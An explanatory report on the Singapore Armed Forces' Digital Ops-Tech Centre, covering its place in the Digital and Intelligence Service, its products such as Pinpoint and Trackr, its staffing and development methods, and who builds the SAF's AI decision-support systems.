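# The Digital Ops-Tech Centre of Singapore's Digital and Intelligence Service: its software, data and AI work

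## What is the Digital Ops-Tech Centre, and where does it sit in the Singapore Armed Forces?

The Digital Ops-Tech Centre (DOTC) is the in-house software unit of the Singapore Armed Forces (SAF). Its engineers, designers and product managers build digital tools for SAF units and the Ministry of Defence (MINDEF). The centre belongs to the Digital and Intelligence Service (DIS), the youngest of the SAF's four services. Since March 2025 it has been part of a DIS command called the SAF C4 and Digitalisation Command (SAFC4DC), where C4 stands for command, control, communications and computers. The same command contains the SAF AI Centre, a separate unit that develops artificial intelligence for the SAF. MINDEF had given much of that work to the DOTC in 2022, before the AI Centre existed, so descriptions of the DOTC from that year are out of date.

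### The fourth service

The Army, Navy and Air Force cover land, sea and air, and the DIS covers what MINDEF calls the digital domain. Ng (2025), then Minister for Defence, told Parliament in *Speech by Minister for Defence, Dr Ng Eng Hen* that the SAF had become a modern four-service military able to operate in all four domains.

The people and units of the DIS are older than the service. In April 2012 MINDEF inaugurated a "C4I community" (the I stands for intelligence), which brought together image analysts, drone operators, communications operators and naval intelligence analysts from across the SAF (Malay Mail, 2022). MINDEF announced the new service in March 2022. Its case for turning the community into a full service was largely that equal standing with the other three services would improve recruitment, professional development and careers. Colonel Letchumanan Narayanan, who ran the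 office that set up the DIS, made a similar argument that October. He called the digital domain "a full-fledged domain of contestation" and thought that a proper service structure would make it easier to find, keep and train the right staff (Teo, 2022).

The DIS held its inauguration parade on 28 October 2022. Its first chief, Brigadier-General Lee Yi-Jin, had previously led both military intelligence and the C4I community. According to MINDEF's *Establishment of the Digital and Intelligence Service*, he had worked out much of the new service's mission and structure. MINDEF's *Fact Sheet* (2022), from the day of the parade, gave the DIS the tasks of defending Singapore against digital threats and helping the whole SAF operate as one networked force. Most of the DOTC's work falls under the second task.

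### Terms

Official accounts of this work often use several terms. *Command and control* is how commanders see a situation, decide what to do, and direct forces. In the SAF, part of it runs on software. The Star's *Singapore and US strengthen defence ties with new AI agreement* (2024) reports that the SAF upgraded its command and control information system in 2021 with algorithms that propose the best matches of weapons to targets. *Sensemaking* is turning many reports, images and sensor readings into an understanding of a situation. *Decision support* is software that proposes or compares options and leaves the choice to a person. One example is a helicopter planning tool that the air force tried out in Australia in October 2026, which cut planning time from two hours to 20 minutes, according to *RSAF trials new tools at Exercise Wallaby* (Wong, 2026). The terms overlap. Software that matches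 weapons to targets inside a command and control system is also decision support, and it depends on a person or program having first made sense of the sensor data.

*Ops-tech* joins "operations" and "technology". In SAF usage it means that operators and engineers develop a capability together from the start, so that its users help shape the design. Engineers outside the DOTC also use the term. One at the Defence Science and Technology Agency (DSTA) speaks of a "close ops-tech partnership" with military personnel on the agency's *What We Do* page. The DOTC used the term on its *News* page in November 2025, after its software engineers went to Exercise Wallaby, a large SAF exercise in Australia, to refine tools while troops were using them.

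DSTA acquires and engineers systems for the SAF, and DSO National Laboratories (DSO) is Singapore's defence research organisation. MINDEF groups them with its other technology organisations as the Defence Technology Community. Both work on decision support, including with the French AI company Mistral (Mistral, 2026). Unlike them, the DOTC belongs to one of the armed services. In a written reply to a parliamentary question in August, the current Minister for Defence, Chan Chun Sing, said that all four services have innovation bodies that experiment, build prototypes and scale up what works (Chan, 2026). He gave the example of the air force's RSAF Agile Innovation Digital, whose software shortened the process of qualifying air force engineers from six months to four. A tool built by people in uniform therefore did not necessarily come from the DOTC.

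### From announcement to working unit, 2022 to 2024

MINDEF set out the purpose of the DOTC in its *Fact Sheet* (2022) of 30 June 2022, four months before the DIS was established. The ministry promised the SAF a "quick response force" for new operational needs in the digital domain, which in context means developers who can produce software quickly when a unit turns out to need it. It also promised a "digital core well-versed in Data Science and Artificial Intelligence", a standing body of specialists. The centre was to be the SAF's centre of excellence for digital expertise, with partners in the Defence Technology Community, the government's digital agencies, universities and industry.

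In this first plan, MINDEF described the DOTC as a place to develop experts at least as much as to make products. The specialists would rotate between the centre, the SAF's operational units and the outside partners. The centre would also give operational units tools, a working environment and mentors for their own projects.

By October the DIS consisted of a headquarters, several staff departments, four commands and the DOTC, which was alongside the commands on the organisation chart, not under any of them. The Joint Intelligence Command supplied intelligence for early warning and for decisions about operations. The SAF C4 Command/Cybersecurity Task Force ran and defended the military's networks. The Digital Defence Command worked on protection against electronic attack and on psychological defence. The DIS Training Command was still only planned, and was expected in 2023. Strategy was the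 job of a staff department, the Joint Digital and C4 Department, which wrote the digital master plan for the whole SAF and worked with the Defence Technology Community on technical standards for its digital products.

MINDEF's June description of the DOTC mentioned a quick response force and a core of people versed in data science and AI. Its October description kept the core but referred to "agile responses" instead of the force. Colonel Letchumanan said, "Think of it as a digital software start-up within the SAF." He expected it to write software rapidly, using the latest software engineering and machine learning techniques. In the foreign press, C4ISRNET's *Singapore unveils new cyber focused military service* (2022) also mentioned both the quick-response force and the core of personnel skilled in data science and AI.

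A DOTC vacancy notice, Digital Ops-Tech Centre's *Software Engineer*, dates the centre's creation to October 2022. Yet four months later, MINDEF wrote in its *Update on the Digital and Intelligence Service (DIS)' Capability Development Efforts* (2023) that the DIS was still "in the midst of establishing" the centre, which was due to become operational in 2024. MINDEF also changed the mandate slightly. It now listed software engineering first among the centre's skills, ahead of data science and AI, and added the job of building "cross-cutting digital products", meaning products that serve more than one part of the SAF.

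The centre met its target date, according to its head, Colonel David Kok. He described its first two years in MINDEF's *The Digital Ops-Tech Centre Enhances In-House Software Engineering for the SAF* (2024), when Heng Chee How, the Senior Minister of State for Defence, visited on 30 October 2024. A small team started in late 2022 and spent its first year raising skills, bringing in technology professionals, and settling its technical practices, policies and working environments. In 2024, Kok said, "it came together in an operational DOTC". He did not define "operational", but by then the centre had at least one product in wide use, the image and video platform Pinpoint.

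MINDEF's account of the visit also describes the core differently, as an "in-house engineering and product development core" that builds digital products and promotes good practice in ops-tech. This description no longer mentions data science. The account still mentions AI, but as a feature the centre was about to add to Pinpoint and as one of the technologies Heng wanted the SAF to exploit.

### The SAF AI Centre and the 2025 reorganisation

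By the time of Heng's visit, the SAF probably had a separate unit for AI. Digital Ops-Tech Centre's *AI Senior Developer*, a vacancy notice republished by a commercial job board, describes the SAF AI Centre (SAIC) as a DIS unit established in August 2024 and calls it a "centre of excellence for Artificial Intelligence". MINDEF confirms the year but not the month. The job board listed the notice under the DOTC's name, which may reflect shared recruitment or only the board's own labelling, but the text treats the AI Centre as a separate unit. MINDEF's *AI Senior Developer*, the government's own vacancy notice from 2026, also treats it as separate and assigns it the SAF's "operational data science challenges". That work is close to the speciality the ministry had planned for the DOTC in 2022.

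The two units came under one commander in March 2025, a change MINDEF announced on 3 March in its *Fact Sheet* (2025). Until then, the SAF C4 Command/Cybersecurity Task Force had both run and guarded the networks. The DIS split these jobs by giving the guarding to a new Defence Cyber Command, which also took over the Cyber Defence Group, the centre for cyber testing and the Cyber Staff, formerly a staff department. The rest of the old command became SAFC4DC and took on digitalisation as an added mission. MINDEF wanted one command to hold both software and hardware so that it could work on the SAF's whole "digital technology stack", from the networks to the applications people use.

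SAFC4DC brings together four units:

- The C4 Operations Group operates and manages the SAF's strategic networks. It came across from the old command.
- The Operations Support IT Group plans, develops and manages the information technology that supports the operations of MINDEF and the SAF.
- The DOTC contributes in-house engineering and product development. It gave up its separate place beside the commands.
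- The SAF AI Centre has the task of prompting new uses of AI, speeding up adoption, and growing "organic" expertise, meaning expertise among the SAF's own people.

Official accounts differ on when the AI Centre was established. MINDEF's fact sheet lists it among "three existing entities" and gives 2024 as its year of establishment. But in *Speech by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen at the Inauguration*, delivered on 18 March, Ng (2025) said that SAFC4DC would bring in the DOTC "and establish the SAF AI Centre, alongside the existing C4 Operations Group". He left out the Operations Support IT Group. The fact sheet is the better guide because its list is fuller and the vacancy notice also gives a month in 2024. Ng may have meant that the AI Centre would take its permanent form inside the new command, or he may have shortened the list for the ceremony.

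The command's first head was Brigadier-General Wong Hong Kai, according to a caption in MINDEF's *The Digital and Intelligence Service Inaugurates the Defence Cyber Command* (2025). The DOTC kept its own name, website and head after he took up the post. James Kwek was head of the DOTC by August 2026, according to the Digital Ops-Tech Centre's *Meet the Team*.

This arrangement appears to still hold in December 2026. The DIS has since gained one more working command, the Training Command, which MINDEF had once expected in 2023. AsiaOne's *SAF's Digital and Intelligence Service launches new training command* (2026) reported its inauguration on 6 November 2026. The command trains people in six fields, including "digital", but its first schools deal mainly with intelligence, imagery and cyber defence. More schools will follow in 2027. Neither the DOTC nor the AI Centre moved. The Digital and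 Intelligence Service's *Our Commands* now lists five commands (cyber, digital defence, training, intelligence and SAFC4DC) and places the DOTC inside SAFC4DC.

### A narrower mission

The same DIS page sums up the DOTC in a single sentence: it develops "a capable software workforce to deliver digital solutions". Set against the mandate of June 2022, the change is plain. The standing body of experts is still there, but their subject has gone from data science and AI to software. The DOTC describes itself in the same way. In Digital Ops-Tech Centre's *Mission* it undertakes to raise a software workforce whose products "can drive new fighting concepts or enhance existing workflows", and mentions neither AI nor data science. A government vacancy notice from May 2026, Digital and Intelligence Service's *Senior Software Engineer*, likewise speaks of best practice in software engineering and of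 "digital solutions". (It also calls the DOTC "newly established", more than three years after its founding.)

The titles have changed to match. In 2022 the DOTC was to be the centre of excellence for the SAF's digital expertise as a whole. In a later vacancy notice, Digital Ops-Tech Centre's *Senior Software Engineer*, it is the centre of excellence for software engineering. AI Singapore, a government-backed research and talent programme that works with the SAF AI Centre, calls that unit the centre of excellence for AI. The DOTC's staff page of August 2026 fits this division, grouping people under software engineering, cyber, product design, product management and corporate services, with no heading for data science or AI.

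No official document announces a transfer of the AI mission from the DOTC to the AI Centre. The AI Centre also cannot fully explain the DOTC's focus on software, since MINDEF had begun to put software engineering first in February 2023, well over a year before the AI Centre appeared. A simpler reading is that the DOTC grew into a software house because its early team set out to build one. In 2024, Kok described the aim as "a quality in-house software engineering core". The two units have different missions, but the DOTC still uses AI in its products and working methods. In October 2026, it posted a report by staff who had visited London to look at AI-enabled software development and its uses in defence.

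## What has the centre built, and what does the AI in it do?

The DOTC presents four products on its website. Its *Overview* calls two of them "AI-powered": Pinpoint, a library for photographs and videos, and Pressify, a library for articles. The other two automate routine administration. Trackr keeps attendance and training records, and Telepost sends messages in bulk.

| Product | Users | Task | AI features |
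|---|---|---|---|
| Pinpoint | Public officers and military personnel | Store, tag, search and share images and videos | Facial recognition for tagging; search by meaning and by picture at prototype stage in early 2025 |
| Pressify | MINDEF and SAF staff | Organise, read and publish articles | Probably tag suggestions, summaries and translation |
| Trackr | SAF units; also offered to other public bodies | Record activities and attendance, calculate readiness | None described |
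| Telepost | Mainly the Navy | Send scheduled and targeted messages over Telegram | None described |

### Pinpoint

Pinpoint began at a hackathon. *PinPoint* (2023), a January entry on the government's hackathon site, describes image archives as "massive file dumps" in which an old picture is almost impossible to find. The team proposed a cloud library with AI-generated tags. The entry does not mention the DOTC, but its name and purpose match those of the centre's Pinpoint. The DOTC's *Does Pinpoint Get the Point?* (2023) also traces Pinpoint to a hackathon and calls it the centre's first collaboration with Open Government Products, a Singapore government software team.

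The design replaces folders with tags. In a folder system, whoever saves a picture chooses its location and name, and others have to guess both to find it. A tagged photograph of a minister at a naval base can turn up in a search for the minister, the base or the event. The DOTC tested a prototype in three sessions in 2023. Some testers handled event photography and others analysed the content of media collections, so the centre intended the design for more than publicity work from the start. The centre reported that the testers liked the interface and expected it to improve their work, but published no task times or success rates.

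Facial recognition is the only AI function that the DOTC describes in the released product. According to DOTC's *Pinpoint*, the software identifies "notable figures" such as ministers and public sector leaders and tags the pictures they appear in. The centre keeps adding to the list of people. Users can combine tags and filters to narrow a search. The DOTC has not published an error rate. If the software fails to recognise someone, the photograph will not appear in searches for that person until somebody tags it by hand.

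The platform offers free, unlimited storage and runs on the Government on Commercial Cloud, the state's arrangement for using commercial cloud services. It accepts material classified up to RESTRICTED, so more sensitive material, such as secret intelligence imagery, must be stored elsewhere. Teams can set up separate workspaces and give members different levels of permission, according to *Features & Roadmap* in the Government Technology Agency's product catalogue. DOTC's *Insights from Stack Conference 2024 on the Launch of Pinpoint* (2024) explains that the developers avoided fixing every role and its rights at the outset because people's roles change over time. This took more work at the beginning but made the system easier to maintain.

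Pinpoint launched in late March 2024. Its product manager, Eunice Lee, told MINDEF that more than 300 units and agencies from MINDEF, the SAF and the rest of the government had joined by the end of October. This figure doesn't show how many people in each organisation use the platform or how often, and neither MINDEF nor the DOTC appears to have published a newer one. Vijeykannen Ng, an engineer on the team, recalled in an interview with the DOTC (2025) that users had hesitated until he built video upload, which brought "significant user growth", but he gave no number.

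Lee listed the uses as organising media, planning photo shoots, communicating with media in real time, and internal training. GovTech's *Getting Started* also suggests crisis response and strategic decision-making to new users, but does not report that anyone has tried these uses.

### Searching by meaning and by picture

A tag search can find only what a person or the facial recognition software has already labelled. In October 2024 MINDEF announced two "upcoming" features that would remove this limit. Semantic search would let users describe the picture they want in ordinary words, and reverse image search would find pictures similar to one they supply.

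The DOTC has published only an outline of the design. Foo Chi Fa, a software engineer who helped build the features, told the DOTC (2025) in February that they used an "image-text multimodal foundational model" that maps its inputs to a "latent space". The model accepts both pictures and text and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates in that space. Foo did not name the model or explain how Pinpoint measures closeness, so what follows is the general technique and may differ from Pinpoint's own method.

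1. Developers choose a model trained on many pictures with captions, so that a picture and a fitting description receive similar vectors.
2. The software runs every photograph in the library through the model once and stores the resulting vectors.
3. A user types a query, such as "soldiers crossing a river", and the same model turns the words into a vector.
4. The software compares the query's vector with each stored vector and lists the photographs from closest to furthest.

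A common measure for the last step is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To calculate it, the software multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors, adds the results, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a score of 0 means they are at right angles.

Suppose that each vector has only two numbers. The query is at (0.8, 0.6), a photograph of soldiers wading through water is at (0.6, 0.8), and a photograph of a parade is at (1, 0). All three vectors have length 1, so the division changes nothing:

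- Soldiers in water: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96
- Parade: 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80

The picture of the wading soldiers ranks first, although nobody has tagged it "river". Real models use hundreds of numbers or more per vector, and a person can rarely say what a single number means. The ranking only compares pictures in the library. If the parade were the only picture there, it would rank first with its score of 0.80, and the user would have to notice that it was the wrong picture. Reverse image search follows the same steps, with a picture in place of the typed query.

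It is unclear whether either feature has reached users. In February 2025 Foo said that the team had a working prototype and would release it that year. The DOTC's undated product page describes only tags and filters. GovTech's catalogue entry does the same, but GovTech last updated it in March 2025, too early to show a later release. No headline on the DOTC's news page from October 2025 to October 2026 announces a release. The centre may have added the features without publicity, but the prototype is the latest stage it has publicly confirmed.

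### Can reverse image search authenticate a picture?

MINDEF said that the new search features could help agencies "authenticate sources readily to combat misinformation". Reverse image search can do part of this job. If a photograph spreads online as a picture of this morning's training accident, but a search finds it in an album from 2019, the claim is false. A search could also find the official original of a doctored photograph, and a person could then compare the two.

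A search that finds nothing proves very little, because the picture may be new and genuine, a recent fabrication, or an old picture that nobody uploaded to the library. A match shows only that an earlier copy exists, and that copy may also be staged or altered.

Different pictures can also have similar vectors. Two photographs of the same parade taken from neighbouring seats may score close to 1, and so may an original and a copy with one face replaced. To establish that a picture is genuine, an investigator needs evidence of its origin, such as the photographer's account, the original file, or a record of who has held it since. Pinpoint might help with photographs that officials took themselves, since its users sign in with government email addresses and a colleague could ask the uploader. For a stranger's picture from the internet, it could at best show that the picture had been used before.

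### Pinpoint at Exercise Forging Sabre

In September 2025 the DOTC took part in Exercise Forging Sabre for the first time, bringing a version of Pinpoint. The SAF holds the exercise every two years to practise finding and striking targets, and this was the tenth. It ran from 6 to 21 September at Mountain Home Air Force Base in Idaho, with more than 800 people from the SAF and the Defence Technology Community, according to MINDEF.

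The DOTC (2025) reported in October that it had worked on footage with the SAF Content Generation Hub, which was producing media for information operations. Information operations use information to influence what an opponent or another audience believes and does. The DOTC did not describe the finished products or their intended audience.

The hub needed to get through a lot of material quickly, so the DOTC built what Lee called an "operations-focused variant" of Pinpoint. It took in large volumes of media from several sources automatically, processed them, and let the hub and other units find the footage they wanted. Lee did not explain what the processing involved. It may have included AI tagging, as in the ordinary Pinpoint, but the DOTC did not mention AI in its account of the exercise.

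Lee went to Idaho, where she checked that the software fitted the hub's way of working and looked for ways to improve it. She worked with engineers in Singapore, who updated the software during the exercise.

The DOTC said the platform "accelerated" the making of media products and "significantly" streamlined the work. It published no measurements to support this, such as the volume of footage, the number of updates, or production times with and without the tool. It quoted only Lee, who manages the product. A comment from the hub's own staff would have been better evidence.

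MINDEF's fact sheet on the exercise does not mention the DOTC or Pinpoint. It credits software changes on site to the air force's RSAF Agile Innovation Digital, which worked with DSTA on the cycle from observing a target to acting on it. MINDEF's *Exercise Forging Sabre 2025 Showcases the SAF’s Adaptability and Hones Multi-level Integration* (2025) reports that Chan visited Idaho and praised how engineers and operators kept changing their processes during the exercise. The engineers he named were DSTA's, though the description would also fit the DOTC's work. The DOTC is therefore the only source for what Pinpoint did in Idaho, and its account does not connect the platform to the strike software.

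### Pressify

Pressify is for people who have to read and pass on many articles. Only MINDEF and SAF staff can use it, and they sign in with a work email address and a one-time password. The software suggests tags for each article a user uploads. It can also write a short summary and translate foreign text into English with one click, according to DOTC's *Pressify*. Teams can save articles to a shared collection, and a built-in editor lets them publish their own.

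The DOTC now describes Pressify differently than it did in the product's early days. At Army Innovation Day on 2 November 2024, the DOTC (2024) showed Pressify as a "digital publishing tool" for making reports, briefs and presentations. In its account of the event, the centre described Pinpoint as "AI-assisted" but did not mention AI in connection with Pressify. It may have added Pressify's AI functions later or left them out of a short description.

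Pressify comes closest of the four products to sensemaking, but it summarises each article separately. The DOTC does not describe any function that compares articles, detects contradictions between them or combines them into one account of events, so that work stays with the reader. Readers who rely on the summaries also need to know how often the summaries omit or distort something important, but the DOTC has not published error rates. It has also not published the name of the underlying model or a user count.

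### Trackr and Telepost

Trackr has the most detailed usage figures of the centre's products, though no AI is described in it. Units mainly use it to track heat acclimatisation, the gradual build-up of activity that prepares soldiers to train safely in hot weather. Commanders need to know whether each soldier's acclimatisation is "current", meaning still valid. Units used to work this out by hand in spreadsheets, which was slow and led to mistakes. Now they record activities and attendance in Trackr, and the software calculates each soldier's status. Commanders can see the whole unit's records, and soldiers can check their own on a phone by logging in with Singpass, Singapore's national digital identity. When a soldier moves to another unit, the new unit can see the same record.

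By June 2025 more than 30 units were using Trackr for over 10,000 people, according to DOTC's *More Efficient Heat Acclimatisation Currency Tracking with Trackr* (2025). They had logged 16,000 activities and 830,000 attendance records, or about 52 records per activity, which suggests regular use. DOTC says that Trackr improves training safety and cuts paperwork, but it has not published injury figures or hours saved. DOTC's *Trackr* credits the calculations to "sophisticated algorithms", but the task it describes, working out a status from attendance records, needs only fixed rules. The centre plans to extend the product to other kinds of readiness.

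Telepost came out of a hackathon too. The DOTC built it with the Republic of Singapore Navy on top of the commercial messaging app Telegram, and navy staff know it as RSNPost. A personnel officer can write to the whole navy, a chosen group or one person, and schedule messages. DOTC's *Telepost* also describes a dashboard that shows which messages have failed to arrive, so staff can follow up. The DOTC calls the product secure but, unlike with Pinpoint, does not state the highest classification of information it may carry.

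The Naval Personnel Department sends thousands of personalised messages through Telepost every day, according to DOTC's *Always in the Loop* (2025). The centre cites this as proof that the product works and says it has significantly improved "engagement and responsiveness". The daily volume shows that the navy relies on the tool. The centre has not published reply or reading rates from before and after Telepost's introduction, which it would need to show that people respond more.

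## Who works at the centre, and how do its teams develop software?

The DOTC appears to be a small unit. In August 2026 its staff page listed 36 people: its head (James Kwek), 22 software engineers, four product managers, three product designers, one cyber risk consultant and five people in corporate services. The page may leave out some staff, and it does not identify any reservists. Neither MINDEF nor the DOTC appears to have published a headcount or budget for the centre.

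Product managers decide what a team should build and in what order, designers work out how people will use it, and engineers write the software and keep it running. Eunice Lee, then Pinpoint's product manager, told the DOTC in March 2025 that she was "the bridge between leadership and the product team". People sometimes take on work from another role or change roles. Lee's designer learned enough programming to make simple changes to the interface herself. Bryan Lian, who went to Australia as a software engineer in 2025, was a product manager by the following August.

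Experience is concentrated in a few engineers. Sixteen of the 22 have the basic title of software engineer, five are senior engineers, and one is a principal engineer.

### Soldiers, civilians and reservists

Some of the engineers are military specialists. Foo Chi Fa, who worked on Pinpoint's image search, told the DOTC that he joined the SAF as an intelligence officer after studying computer science. He then realised he preferred software engineering and moved to a career track for C4 experts. He spent 12 months with Open Government Products before returning to the DOTC. He built an online waiting room for the National Day Parade ticket ballot, probably during that attachment. It had to cope with surges of up to 200,000 active users. MINDEF had promised rotations like his in its 2022 plan for the centre.

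The centre has recruited civilians almost from the start. DOTC's *Tech for Public Good Hiring* (2022) records a recruitment event in December 2022, two months after the centre's creation. The centre also advertised a software engineering job on a commercial job board as a "non-uniformed DXO position", meaning a post for a Defence Executive Officer, a civilian employee of MINDEF. Applicants had to be Singapore citizens with two to three years' experience. The Digital and Intelligence Service wanted at least six years' experience for a permanent senior post in 2026. DOTC's *Principal Engineer*, another reposted notice, requires at least ten years, including five in technical leadership, but accepts education in any field. At least one product manager, Joe Quak, came from the online fashion retailer Zalora.

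Reservists, whom Singapore calls operationally ready national servicemen (NSmen), also work at the centre. They have completed full-time national service and return for periods of duty. Under the Enhanced Expertise Deployment Scheme, NSmen with specialised civilian skills can take up roles in the DIS. Heng Chee How met the scheme's first group of software engineers during his visit in October 2024. He told MINDEF that they could enlarge the developer teams or supply niche expertise in times of need, and that they would prepare by working with the regular staff during their annual service.

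This plan works only if engineers who return briefly can quickly become useful. Caleb Chiam, one of the NSmen, said that the centre's practices and standards matched those in industry, which should make this easier. After Chan Chun Sing visited in September 2025, the DOTC (2025) reported that its NSmen were helping to develop "critical software for SAF's operations", but did not name the software. The DOTC also reported that Captain Liang Yuanruo, one of its NSmen, won the DIS NSman of the Year award in July 2026. The centre has not published how many NSmen it has.

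### From a user's problem to a working product

In its product overview, the DOTC lists the stages of its method as problem discovery, rapid prototyping, "MVP development" and continuous feedback. MVP stands for minimum viable product, the simplest version that people can put to real use. Pinpoint is the best example of the method because several members of its team have described their work.

The problem was that staff could not find old pictures in large archives. Joel Tai, a senior product designer, told the DOTC that at this stage he generally talks to the people involved, studies how they work and maps where they run into trouble, looking for needs they have not mentioned as well as those they have. He then sketches several solutions and turns them into prototypes. People can try a prototype before engineers spend months building the product, so a bad idea wastes less work. Pinpoint's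 three test sessions in 2023 were part of this stage.

Lee recalled that her colleagues were once about to start building a feature they had little confidence in. She called an unplanned brainstorming session, and they came up with a completely new design. She said users responded very well to it, but she did not name the feature.

Pinpoint's first public version came out in March 2024. Feedback affected details such as its permissions, and users told the team that they found role-based permissions intuitive, according to the DOTC. Video upload was the feature that won over hesitant users, which shows the risk of releasing a minimal product. If the first version lacks something people need, they may stop using it before they ask for the missing feature.

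The engineers then have to fit feedback in with their other work. Quak told the DOTC that a team needs a disciplined way to collect comments, regular sessions to review them, and a roadmap flexible enough to include new ideas. Lee said that she consults several users before making a change and tests it with them when relevant. Asked for a film tagline for her job, she gave "100 Ways to Say No". By February 2025 the team was building prototypes again, this time of search by meaning and by picture.

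These accounts come from interviews that the DOTC uses for recruitment, and most end with an invitation to apply. They are useful evidence of how the staff want to work, but they contain no example of a product that the centre abandoned and do not show how often a team skips a stage.

### Why develop software in-house?

The DOTC says its "100% in-house development team" gives it ownership of the product, knowledge of the SAF, speed, security and lower costs. Under a typical software contract, the customer sets out its requirements before work begins, and later changes may mean new negotiations and a higher price. An in-house team can change its plans after talking to a user, and can use what it learns about one SAF unit when it builds something for another. The centre has not published a comparison of its costs or delivery times with those of contractors, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

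The centre writes its software in-house but still relies on outside suppliers. Telepost depends on Telegram, and Pinpoint runs on commercial cloud services, so a price rise or an outage at one of these companies could affect the centre's products.

DOTC's *Products* lists maintenance among the centre's duties, alongside design and construction. Foo explained that every live product needs an engineer on call to deal with faults, outages and security weaknesses, a job he found important but "mentally taxing". If the 22 engineers on the staff page were split evenly among the four public products, each product would have five or six, and with weekly turns each engineer would be on call about every five or six weeks.

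Frequent software releases add to this burden. Foo said that many faults come from recent updates, and he wished for a button that would restore the previous version. The DOTC wants its principal engineer to guide the use of practices that reduce this risk. One is continuous integration, in which developers combine their changes frequently and run automatic tests on the result. Another is "infrastructure as code", in which engineers describe servers and networks in files so that they can reproduce a working set-up without relying on somebody's memory.

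Teams need to retain knowledge of their software because staff move on. Losing one or two people from a small team can leave the rest with software that none of them fully understands. The DOTC interviewed at least seven staff members for its website in 2025, and four of them, including Lee and Foo, who both worked on Pinpoint, are not on the August 2026 staff page. They may have left or changed posts, or the page may simply omit them. Kwek has also replaced Colonel David Kok as head. Vijeykannen Ng, a Pinpoint engineer who is still listed, told the DOTC that automated processes are especially troublesome when they fail and somebody else built them. He also said that Pinpoint had become more complex and that he wanted its development version to build faster.

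Howard Hung, the head of corporate services, told the DOTC that his small team handles recruitment, personnel and business development, and often has to improvise because standard methods do not always suit a new organisation.

### Exercise Wallaby 2025

The centre's method depends on close contact with users, and at Exercise Wallaby its developers worked beside them. Wallaby, the SAF's largest overseas exercise, takes place every year at Shoalwater Bay in Queensland and involves thousands of people. In 2025 SAFC4DC sent a group of DOTC software engineers and one interface designer. This was the first time SAF software engineers had deployed to the exercise, according to the DOTC (2025).

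The group worked alongside intelligence analysts who were using software the SAF had developed in-house. The engineers and the designer could watch the analysts at work, hear what was slowing them down and change the software. Lian said the team wrote and released new features during the exercise. At Exercise Forging Sabre that September, by contrast, Lee had been on site while the engineers worked from Singapore.

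Releasing changes during the exercise mainly saves time. The developers could find out within days whether a change helped, and correct it if it did not. If they had collected comments in Queensland and fixed the software at home, they might have had to wait a year to test the changes at the next Wallaby.

The DOTC says the deployment "improved mission outcomes", but gives little evidence. It does not name the tool, describe the new features or give the number of releases. It quotes only Lian, one of the developers. A convincing test would compare the analysts' speed or error rate on the same task before and after a release. The centre also does not say how it tested the new features before the analysts relied on them. A faulty update could interrupt an exercise, and could do far more damage in a real operation.

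### The hackathons

A hackathon is a short event at which teams build prototypes to solve set problems. The DOTC organised its first in 2024, and Hung admits that he did not know what a hackathon was when he had to arrange it. The event lasted a month and brought together SAF users, the centre's developers, NSmen and product designers from private companies. Three of the designers described their projects in DOTC's *Designing for Defense* (2024):

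- Geetha's team wanted to automate the assignment of radio frequencies, which staff did by hand. Military units share a limited range of frequencies, and two users who transmit on the same one in the same area can interfere with each other. The hardest part was working out the rules that the software should follow when it assigned them.
- Kenneth's team built a dashboard for managing the radio spectrum. It used a spectrogram, a chart that shows how strong signals are at each frequency over time. Some of the people the team consulted had no clear answers about what they needed.
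- Elyn's team worked on tracking personnel paperwork, a process that she found inefficient and hard to follow. The team made a working demonstration and a separate, more polished prototype to show what a full product could look like.

None of these projects appears among the DOTC's four public products. The centre may have dropped them, handed them to another unit or kept them off its website. Kenneth called his team's result a "proof of concept", which is far from software that a unit can depend on. Part of the difference is engineering. Foo enjoyed the speed of a hackathon at the DOTC, where he used open-source tools and a commercial hosting service, but a product in service also needs security checks, support and somebody on call.

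The second event, the two-week BuildTogether Hackathon, took place in November 2025. The DOTC (2025) said the event brought SAF users and developers together to build "real digital solutions for defence". The centre published photographs but no list of problems, prototypes or winners, so it is unclear whether anything from the hackathon has entered service.

Telepost is the clearest example of a project that went from hackathon to daily use. The navy was using it every day by June 2025, but the DOTC does not name the hackathon that produced it. If the 2024 hackathon was the DOTC's first, Telepost either went from prototype to daily use in well under a year or began at an event that someone else organised. Pinpoint's hackathon took place before the DOTC had held any of its own.

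### AI-assisted software development

AI tools can write code, test it and suggest the causes of faults, which could help a small team with many products to maintain. The centre has shown some interest in these tools through a staff visit to London, which it reported in October 2026 and features on its home page. A photograph of the visit shows two staff members in front of a display by Gartner, a technology research company. They had probably attended Gartner's London conference for software leaders, scheduled for 14 and 15 September. Its programme included sessions on platforms for developing AI applications and on how good documentation helps make AI useful.

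The centre has not necessarily adopted the tools its staff saw on the study visit. There is little public evidence of everyday AI use there, and it comes from individuals. In February 2025 Foo described an AI model he would like to have, one with knowledge of Pinpoint's code that could help on-call engineers find the likely cause of a fault. In October 2025 Quak said he was "still experimenting" with generative AI in his work as a product manager. In its 2026 notice for a senior software engineer, the government does not ask for experience with AI coding tools.

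The DOTC has not announced which AI coding tools its engineers may use, how they check the code these tools produce, or whether they may show SAF code to a model run by an outside company. Foo's on-call assistant would depend on the last of these, because it would need to read the product's code to explain a fault.

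## Who builds the SAF's AI for sensemaking, decision support and command and control?

DSTA built most of the publicly named systems, and the DOTC does not appear to have built any of them. The air force's digital unit, RSAF Agile Innovation Digital (RAiD), makes some of its own, and MINDEF credits other tools to the DIS without saying which DIS units built them.

| System | Task | Who works on it, according to public sources |
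|---|---|---|
| Next Generation Army Command and Control Information System | Plan and coordinate battles | DSTA |
| ARTEMIS | Plan missions and follow the battle from an armoured vehicle | DSTA adds features |
| Soldier C3 | Share battlefield information between soldiers | DSTA adds features |
| TACMAP | Turn drone photographs into 3D maps | DSTA |
| Terrain analysis tools | Study ground and simulate missions | DIS, unit not named |
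| Computer vision for unmanned platforms | Detect and classify objects | DIS, unit not named |
| Helicopter Decision Support System | Propose flight routes | RAiD |
| Generative models for decision support | Help with tasks such as mission planning | MINDEF, DSTA, DSO and Mistral |

Some of these systems may contain little or no AI. DSTA describes ARTEMIS and Soldier C3, for example, without mentioning it.

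### The SAF AI Centre

The AI Centre's official tasks are to promote AI across the SAF and build expertise in it, but neither MINDEF nor the centre appears to have named any of its projects or products. Its job advertisements are the best clues to its work.

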